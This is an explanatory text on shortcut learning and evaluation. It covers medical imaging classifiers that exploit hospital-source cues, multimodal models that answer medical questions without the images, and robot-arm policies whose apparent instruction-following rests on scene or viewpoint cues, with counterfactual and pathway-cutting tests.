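The researchers measured performance by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave an AUC of 0.861.

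The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, where recognizing the hospital system could not help it. So it was not much worse at judging X-rays from Indiana than at judging those from either system alone. Its 0.931 on the combined test was high because telling Mount Sinai images from NIH images also raised its score.

But Indiana's patients differed from the others in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every group and changed only how the cases were divided between the two sources.

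| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from these two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the source predicted the disease, the better the networks did on X-rays from the familiar sources and the worse they did on those from Indiana. The confound would produce this pattern, though the figures in the last column are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The networks in the top and bottom rows may have learned less about lungs, or other features of the Indiana images may have overridden what they had learned.

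A separate network trained to recognise an image's source was right about 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was the metal marker that technicians place at the corner of the image to show which side of the patient is which. Covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided an NIH image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

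Using scans from a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

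### COVID-19 and maps of the important pixels

The confound was worse in many of the COVID-19 detectors built in 2020. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that developers often took all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then matched the disease perfectly.

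To see what such a detector learns, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, using 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and more than 112,000 NIH X-rays of other patients. The networks did very well on new images from these collections, but their predictive performance fell by half on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images instead also did well on new images from that region and badly on images from elsewhere, even though the patients with and without COVID-19 now came from the same region.

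DeGrave and colleagues then used *attribution maps*, also called saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influenced a network's output. Their method gradually changes a reference image into the X-ray and records how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

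An attribution map shows which pixels influenced the output, but not which of their features mattered. If a map highlights a lung, the network may have responded to signs of infection, or only to one collection's images being brighter there. Zech and colleagues call the available methods inexact. A map is therefore best used as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can check with a counterfactual test, changing one feature to see whether the output changes.

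DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the side markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of a patient without the disease. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the sick patient. Exchanging random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

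DeGrave and colleagues also trained a different kind of network to redraw healthy patients' X-rays as COVID-19 X-rays and the reverse. It changed the markers and the image borders, but it also made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. The X-rays therefore contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. The detectors may have used these signs to some extent, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that they accounted for only a minority of the performance.

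### Testing at another hospital

*External validation* means testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. It exposed the weaknesses of both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks. It is the obvious way to check whether a model will work in a new hospital, but it is a less reliable way to check how the model succeeds.

A model can pass external validation by using a shortcut that also works at the test hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse, and it would do well at any hospital that uses this treatment. But in an emergency department it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex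 and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a detector could use it and still pass.

A model can also fail at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The hospital may have milder cases or label them differently. DeGrave and colleagues considered this possibility for the Spanish images, because some of the COVID-19 patients might have had no visible signs in their lungs. The performance gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs, and when they used simpler networks, so shortcuts were still the best explanation. Performance can drop even without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on its original test images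 and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that check whether a property such as sharpness or contrast is enough to separate a collection's COVID-19 images from the rest. Such properties were enough in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A collection that passes these checks may still contain shortcuts based on properties that nobody tested.

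Developers can also try to prevent a model from using a shortcut. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), researchers trained a pneumonia classifier so that its predictions would not depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. It outperformed a standard classifier on images from another hospital. This is fairly good evidence that the standard classifier had used beam direction as a shortcut, and that the images contained something more useful to learn.

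### Answering questions without the image

The networks described so far each did one narrow job. General multimodal models, such as GPT-5, accept text and images together and can answer many kinds of medical question. The text gives them another way to succeed without reading the disease in the image, since a question may contain hints such as the patient's history or a list of possible answers.

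Researchers run a *partial-input test* by withholding the information that the intended capacity needs and checking whether the system still succeeds. For a medical image question, they remove the image to measure how well the model does with the text alone. The same test applies to a robot that should follow instructions (see "Robot arms that appear to follow written instructions") and to a model that should understand the task it is doing (see "Centaur, a model that predicts human choices without being told the task"). *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a fuller version with four conditions: the answer options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, and all three together.

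In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions published in the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six collections of medical questions. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports a similar test of small models.

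| Model and questions | With image | Without image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT-5, NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | Gu and colleagues |
| 13 open-model configurations, six collections | 62.6% | 54.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, four-option questions | 53.9% | 36.5% | *LiteMedCoT-VL* |

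Guessing would give 20% on the 175 selected questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with newer models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images or videos from six sets of questions, three of them medical. These percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy.

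Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. The model could not read X-rays, yet on new questions from the same set it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the success of Miglino and Lund's robots, this result shows that the test is weak, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a system can read X-rays.

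### Where the answers come from

Some of the accuracy that remains without the image comes from legitimate medical reasoning, because a patient's age, symptoms and test results can make a diagnosis likely before anyone sees the scan. But in Wang and colleagues' study, the models scored 29.7% when they received only the answer options.

Exam writers often make the correct option longer and more specific than the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues edited 306 questions to remove this difference without changing the medical content or the correct answer, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 3.5 points when they edited wrong options that were easy to spot because they used words like "always" or "never".

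Familiarity with published questions probably contributes too. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the 175 NEJM questions with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make a question easier, and GPT-5's accuracy with the image did rise, from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the image, its accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of chance. GPT-5 had apparently been relying on associations between a question and its usual set of options, which might have appeared in its training data.

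The way a tester removes the image also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues left it out without comment, models frequently described an image that did not exist and based their answers on it. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped on all three question sets they tried. A tester who uses only the second method may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is sensible, but it makes the drop in accuracy a misleading measure of how much GPT-4o had used the images.

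### What surviving accuracy shows

If a model scores about as well without the image as with it, the test does not require the image. The score without the image estimates how often a system would be right without the intended capacity, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. GPT-5 is only about 1.04 times as likely to answer a *JAMA* question correctly with the image as without it, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that it read the image. For the 175 selected questions, the ratio is about 1.8.

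A model that can answer questions without the images may still use the images when it has them. Similarly, a doctor who could guess the diagnosis from the patient's history may still base the decision on the scan. GPT-5 answered about 601 of the 743 NEJM questions correctly with the images and 502 without them, so the images apparently made the difference on about 100 questions. On the other 502, GPT-5 may have used the image every time, sometimes or never, and the partial-input test cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from a model's output alone whether an answer given with an image depended on it. Asadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both say that their results do not show that models never use images.

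Changing the image while keeping the text is a better test of whether a model uses the image. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle visual understanding. But the two scores add up to 135%, which is also strong evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answers both times, and since the correct option had changed, its scores could not add up to more than 100%.

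*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind. The researchers asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a certain abnormality was present. For the questions about abnormalities, they then swapped in another patient's X-ray. Four systems changed 48–60% of their correct answers when only one of the two patients had the abnormality, and 18–26% when both or neither had it. Their answers therefore depended on the image, but less than they should have. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question whatever the image.

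The study also shows that removing the image can be misleading. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three multimodal models that used images then answered a question about an abnormality, their answer was "no", so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no".

Even the swaps show only that a system uses something in the image, which could still be a shortcut. For example, patients with an abnormality may also have more tubes, or have had their X-rays on a different machine. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore covered the region a radiologist had marked as abnormal. This changed 18–34% of the three multimodal models' correct answers, more than covering a region of the same size elsewhere did. Two radiologists who took the same kind of test changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. An unchanged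 answer doesn't necessarily come from a shortcut, because there is often evidence of disease outside the marked region.

### How well the models do with the image

Models that pass a weak test may still be capable. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with five options each, Asadi and colleagues report scores of 77.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 65.5% for GPT-5.1 when the images were included. They then removed every question that either of these models or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.3% on the remaining questions and GPT-5.1 scored 41.1%.

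The remaining questions are ones that each model had got wrong from the text alone, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its answers would score zero. Despite their lower scores, both models must therefore have used the images for many of these questions. The evidence is weaker for microscopy, where the same procedure left Gemini 3 Pro with 23.2% and GPT-5.1 with 15.4%. Wang and colleagues likewise selected and repaired 1,000 questions to make the text less helpful. Accuracy on these was 5.2% without the image and 26.6% with it, so the open models benefited from the images but still got most of the questions wrong.

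Comparisons with doctors depend heavily on the choice of cases. Lotfinia and colleagues gave three radiologists 80 X-rays that all showed the abnormality they were asked about, and the radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because its output is always "yes". On 200 X-rays, half of which showed the abnormality, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems, which were openly available rather than the strongest commercial ones, scored between 50% and 73%. The four systems that used the images detected most of the abnormalities but gave false positives for 40–49% of the patients without the abnormality.

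## Robot arms that appear to follow written instructions

Robotics researchers have tested robot arms by removing the written instructions and keeping the camera images. On several standard tests, the arms did nearly as well without the instructions, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence that an arm follows written instructions.

These arms run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned to relate text to pictures, and train it further on demonstrations, each consisting of an instruction, camera images, and the movements that carried out the instruction. Roboticists call the trained network a *policy*. The intended capacity is to find the object named in the instruction, wherever it is, and do what the instruction specifies.

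Two simulated test suites, LIBERO and RoboCasa, come up repeatedly below. LIBERO has four parts with ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Object, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In LIBERO-Spatial, the instruction identifies a bowl by its position, such as "next to the ramekin". LIBERO-Long has longer tasks, and LIBERO-Goal has different tasks in the same scene. RoboCasa simulates kitchens, and the version used here has 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it.

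### Policies that never received an instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained the same network with instructions and without them, and compared how often each version succeeded.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
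| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On RoboCasa, the policy without instructions did better than the one with instructions on 10 of the 24 tasks. It did so well because most scenes in these tests are paired with only one task, so the camera image is enough to determine what to do. In LIBERO-Goal, however, the same scene with a bowl, stove and drawer is used for different tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. There, the policy without instructions succeeded about 10% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random.

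This is a partial-input test (see "Medical image models that succeed without reading the disease"), except that Lian and colleagues withheld the instruction during training as well. As with the medical models, the result does not show whether the ordinary policy, which receives the instruction, ignores it. That policy must use the instruction in LIBERO-Goal, because it could not score 97.4% otherwise, but it may or may not use it in LIBERO-Object.

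A policy is about equally likely to succeed in LIBERO-Object whether or not it uses the instruction, but about ten times as likely to succeed in LIBERO-Goal if it does. Success in LIBERO-Goal is therefore better evidence that a policy uses the instruction, though the policy could be using the words to select a memorised movement rather than to find the object they name.

Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings. The ordinary policy succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, while the policy without instructions succeeded in almost none. Whatever the second policy had learned to recognise in the recordings did not help it in the simulation.

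### Why the scene can replace the instruction

Information theory gives a precise reason. Let *l* be the instruction, *v* the scene and *a* the action. The *conditional entropy* H(l | v) measures, in bits, how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the scene. The *conditional mutual information* I(l; a | v) measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the scene is known. It also measures how much the action helps to predict the instruction, because the quantity is symmetrical. Hence

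I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

The inequality holds because H(l | a, v), the uncertainty about the instruction given both the scene and the action, cannot be negative. If the scene already determines the instruction, H(l | v) is zero, and the instruction does not help predict the action.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 demonstrations, half in a kitchen with a white worktop and half in one with a blue worktop. Both kitchens have a bowl, a drawer and a stove. The instruction is usually "put the bowl in the drawer" in the white kitchen and "put the bowl on the stove" in the blue one. The table shows what happens as this pairing becomes less reliable.

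| Demonstrations with the kitchen's usual instruction | H(l \| v) | Best possible score without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% |

In the second row, a policy that looks at the worktop and ignores the instruction would pick the wrong task in only 50 of the 1,000 demonstrations. It would score 95% on a test with the same mixture of tasks, but zero on a test made up only of the unusual pairings. In LIBERO-Goal, ten equally common tasks share a scene, so H(l | v) is about 3.3 bits, and a policy has to get that information from the instruction.

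Lian and colleagues conclude that when the bound is zero, a model cannot learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. This is too strong as a claim about what the network learns. In the first row, the instruction alone predicts the action perfectly, and so does the worktop. A policy that uses only the words would therefore fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses only the colour. Which of the two the network learns may depend on its design and earlier training.

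In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a robot arm can appear to follow written instructions while relying on the camera viewpoint. They trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, filming each task from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. In 99% of test episodes, a model called π0 attempted the task it had seen from that viewpoint in training instead of the one in the instruction. The much smaller SmolVLA never did, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version, the new policy followed the viewpoint in 45% of episodes.

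A similar bound applies to the position *p* of the named object, since I(p; a | l) ≤ H(p | l). If each object always stands in the same place, its position adds no information once the name is known, and a policy can learn to move to a fixed place for each name without locating the object. LIBERO comes close to this condition because it varies the positions of objects only within regions 2 to 5 cm wide, according to *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026).

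### Separating the word, the colour and the position

A counterfactual test of an instruction-following arm separates features that always occurred together in the demonstrations. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with a coffee-making task in which the arm must take one of two objects. The instruction identifies the object by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In the demonstrations, "red" went with a downward movement. For the colour test, the researchers put the red object at the top.

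| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" (now at the top) | "blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on colours, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it was responding to the words, but in the wrong way. Xu and colleagues think it had linked each word directly to a movement, so that "red" made the arm go down whatever was there. The same rule would explain its perfect score on positions, since "top" always requires an upward movement. The perfect score is therefore no better evidence that GR00T-N1.6 had located the object than its score on colours.

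Being-H0.5's scores as a whole suggest that it tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, although it seems to recognise red if one looks only at the red column. π0.5 scored closer to chance and often stopped early, possibly because the word and the image prompted opposite movements. All three models score about 97% or more on LIBERO, as does a policy that Xu and colleagues trained on LIBERO without any earlier robot training.

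In the demonstrations for packing a fast-food order, the table always started with two burgers, and the operator packed one before moving on to the fries. The researchers also ran a test that started with only one burger, and the policies skipped it and went for the fries. One burger on the table had always meant that the first step was done, so the policies could pass the ordinary test without keeping track of what they had done.

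The researchers found similar behaviour on a physical arm. They trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When they moved the fruit to an unfamiliar place, the arm reached for positions it had learned in training. When they asked for a lemon that was not there, the arm picked up another object, or closed its gripper on air if the table was empty.

### Where the arm goes when the object has moved

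In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, because the success rate alone would not show where the arm went when it failed.

In the first test, the requested object and another object swapped places, while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42. The test shows that the arms did not go by the object's current position, but not whether they recognised the scene and repeated its usual task or linked the object's name to a place.

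Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. They used scenes in which the two explanations and the intended capacity each predicted a different destination.

| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's usual place | Requested object itself | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
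| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 200 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 200 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 200 |

In the remaining episodes, the gripper closed somewhere else. The first three models mostly used what Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. They went where the scene's familiar task would have taken them, so the new instruction made little difference. The three π models mostly used an *instruction shortcut*, going to where the named object had stood in the demonstrations for that object.

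The π models would pass a test that only checked whether changing the words changed the behaviour. Harding and Sharadin propose that a relevant change to the input should change the output. Here, the proposal also needs to require that the output change in the right way.

A model that avoids one shortcut may still rely on another. π0 followed the instruction here, but it followed the viewpoint in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment. SmolVLA mostly followed the scene here, but it never followed the viewpoint in their experiment.

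### Attention that follows the moved object

π0.5 had reached the moved object in 42 episodes, so it may have been able to find a named object, even though the other results might suggest that none of the six models could. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked inside the network.

These networks process an input as *tokens*, which are fragments of text or patches of an image. *Attention* is the weight the network places on one token when updating another. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5, but attention did not shift this way in π0 or π0-FAST.

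Across nine moved objects, the name tokens in π0.5 gave the named object 6.4 times as much attention as the average part of the image. When the instruction named a different object, the same part of the image received 1.3 times the average, so the attention depended on the name and not just on how noticeable the object was. In the four other models measured, the named object received between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

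All three π models are built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention also follows the moved object. π0 and π0-FAST lost this pattern during their general robot training, before any training on LIBERO, while π0.5 kept it.

Attention is only indirect evidence of what controls an arm. Gerigk and colleagues trained π0 to give less attention to images, but it still followed the visual cue in 68% of test episodes. The attention in π0.5 could also have had no effect on its movements. If so, the ability to locate the object might be present but unused, or it might be active but overridden (see "What success does and does not show about a capacity").

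### Cutting one pathway at a time

An *internal intervention* blocks or alters one part of a system's processing to test whether the behaviour depends on it. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the *grounding pathway*, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens, and then to the tokens that produce the movement. On the *direct pathway*, information passes from the instruction straight to the movement tokens.

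Zhang and colleagues cut each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero throughout the network, while keeping the images and the instruction the same. If the grounding was unused, cutting its pathway should not change how often the arm reached the moved object. If the grounding was active but the direct pathway overrode it, cutting the grounding pathway should make the arm reach the object less often, and cutting the direct pathway should make it do so more often.

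In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's object had been in training, so the arm might have reached it by a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues excluded those reaches, which left 29 reaches in 200 episodes before any cut.

| Connection cut in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
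| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The last column can exceed the first because it counts successes in all five tasks. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition showed the same pattern, with 35 reaches before any cut, none without the grounding pathway and 71 without the direct pathway.

The fall from 29 to 0 shows that the grounding pathway was already guiding the arm in the episodes where it reached the object. The rise from 29 to 64 shows that the direct pathway had been preventing the arm from reaching the object in other episodes. Cutting a connection cannot give a network information about where an object is, so if the arm finds the object more often after the cut, the network must already have had that information.

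When Zhang and colleagues cut both pathways, the arm reached the object only 4 times. The additional reaches after the direct cut alone therefore depended on the grounding pathway. They did not happen by chance once the arm had stopped going to the old place.

Another experiment showed that the content of the instruction mattered. For alphabet soup, the researchers gave the image tokens the normal instruction but varied what the movement tokens received directly. When the movement tokens also received the normal instruction, the arm went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes. When they received an instruction for another object, or none, it did so in 9. Replacing the instruction thus had the same effect as cutting the connection, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

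In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway cut. In the larger repeat, it did so in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway cut. When the object is in its usual place, locating it by sight and relying on its learned position produce the same movement, so either pathway is usually enough. An earlier study cut direct access to the instruction in the original LIBERO tasks and found little effect on success. Cutting a pathway was informative only when Zhang and colleagues combined it with a counterfactual scene in which the two pathways led to different movements.

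The arm's failures were therefore poor evidence that π0.5 lacked the capacity. It is more plausible that π0 lacked it, since its attention did not follow the moved object and it made no reaches at all once its direct pathway was cut. Yet before the cuts the two models had behaved much alike, usually going to the object's old location.

The pathways are not fully separate. The instruction tokens contain information from the image, so the direct pathway is not purely verbal, and the image tokens may carry some of the shortcut. The capacity in π0.5 is also limited. Even without the direct pathway, the arm reached the object in only 64 of 200 episodes, and its attention did not pick out the barbecue sauce by name. All these experiments used a single simulated arm.

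### More varied demonstrations

The most obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations in which the shortcut fails. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0 on a physical arm with two cameras, pairing each camera's viewpoint with a different object and instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the arm succeeded in 20% of attempts and often did the task that had been paired with the viewpoint in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, and the arm no longer chose its task according to the viewpoint.

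The information bound explains why a third object could help with the first two. Without it, each viewpoint appeared with only one instruction, so H(l | v) was zero. With it, each viewpoint appeared with two instructions. H(l | v) was then one bit if the two were equally common, and the policy could no longer fit the demonstrations without using the words. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint also raised success, to 55%.

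More variety can reduce success if it is tied to the task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

They also derived a formula for two collections of demonstrations that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common. The viewpoint then reveals which collection a demonstration came from, which is one bit of information about the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the link is

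4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each collection. With one task and one viewpoint in each collection, C is 0 and the link is 1. With five equally common tasks and five viewpoints in each, C is about 9.3 and the link falls to 0.30. The viewpoint still reveals the collection, however. More variety within each collection makes the cue a smaller part of what there is to learn, but removing it requires overlap between the collections.

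Large datasets have the same problem. Open X-Embodiment combines over a million recordings from many laboratories, and recordings from different laboratories mostly have little visual overlap. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another part.

Even demonstrations without a shortcut may not produce the intended capacity. Emukpere and colleagues trained SmolVLA to grasp whichever of five objects on a table the instruction named. When each object stayed within a small region, the arm succeeded in 90% of attempts. When the objects could be anywhere, so that the name no longer indicated where to reach, it succeeded in 2%, even with 100,000 demonstrations. The arm grasped some object in 12% of those attempts. Choosing among the five at random would make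 about a fifth of those grasps correct, or about 2% of attempts, so there is no sign that the instruction affected the choice. Another model, π0.5, did slightly better, with 6% success.

The paper argues that the arm can still grasp objects when it fails to follow instructions. The fully random condition hardly supports this, since the arm seldom grasped anything. A better test used the small regions but left some combinations of object and region out of training. SmolVLA succeeded with 44% of the familiar combinations and none of the new ones, though it still grasped something in 31% of its attempts at the latter.

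### Changing what training rewards

Collecting new demonstrations is expensive, so researchers have also tried to get more from existing ones. Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, adds a term to the training objective that rewards a *log-likelihood ratio*:

log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v)

The first part is high when the scene and the action together are enough to work out the instruction, and the second is high when the scene alone is enough. The difference therefore rewards actions that reveal something about the instruction that the scene does not. Each demonstration is processed twice, once with the instruction hidden from the part of the network that prepares the action and once with it visible.

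Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change to the network's design, without the new objective, accounted for only 2.3 points of this gain. Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal. The RoboCasa result is weak evidence of following instructions, because a policy given no instructions scored 44.6%. In a more relevant experiment, Lian and colleagues collected demonstrations with a physical arm and four vegetables in the same scene. The new objective raised success from 71 to 97 of 120 attempts.

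The information bound still limits this objective. Averaged over the demonstrations, the true log-likelihood ratio equals I(l; a | v), which is zero if the scene always determines the instruction. The method should therefore help most where the data leave some ambiguity about the instruction. Lian and colleagues regard collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution.

Gerigk and colleagues tried to make the visual cue harder to use. During training, an additional classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while the visual part of the network changes to make this difficult. This leaves the instruction as a more stable guide to the task than the image. In the experiment with exchanged viewpoints, π0's success rose from 0% to 48%, and it stopped following the viewpoint.

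The method was less reliable for π0.5. It worked in two of three training runs, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues tested it only with pairs of tasks. They found that a simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features, even though the policy had stopped depending on that cue. Finding a cue inside a network therefore does not show that the network's behaviour depends on it.

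### Strengthening the grounding pathway

If π0.5 can already locate some objects, it may not need retraining for those. Zhang and colleagues' *pathway-separated guidance* corrects the movement while the arm is running. π0.5 generates each short stretch of movement by starting from random values and adjusting them in ten steps. At each step, the method calculates the adjustment three times: normally (*m*), with the image tokens cut off from the object names (*m₁*), and with the movement tokens cut off from the instruction (*m₂*). The differences measure what each pathway contributes:

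g = m − m₁

d = m − m₂

The corrected adjustment is m + 5g − d, which amplifies the grounding contribution and removes the direct one.

In an invented example, positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. If *m* is −1.0, *m₁* is −1.3 and *m₂* is −0.1, then *g* is 0.3 and *d* is −0.9. The corrected adjustment is −1.0 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the arm now heads for the object.

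The example also shows why amplifying the instruction as a whole would not work. The two pathways together contribute −0.6, so strengthening their combined effect would push the arm further towards the old place. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind and found that π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes instead of 21.

With pathway-separated guidance, π0.5 reached the moved object in 52.6% of 500 episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the weights 5 and 1 partly using episodes that were also in the evaluation. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those used to choose the weights, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, which is probably a better estimate of the benefit.

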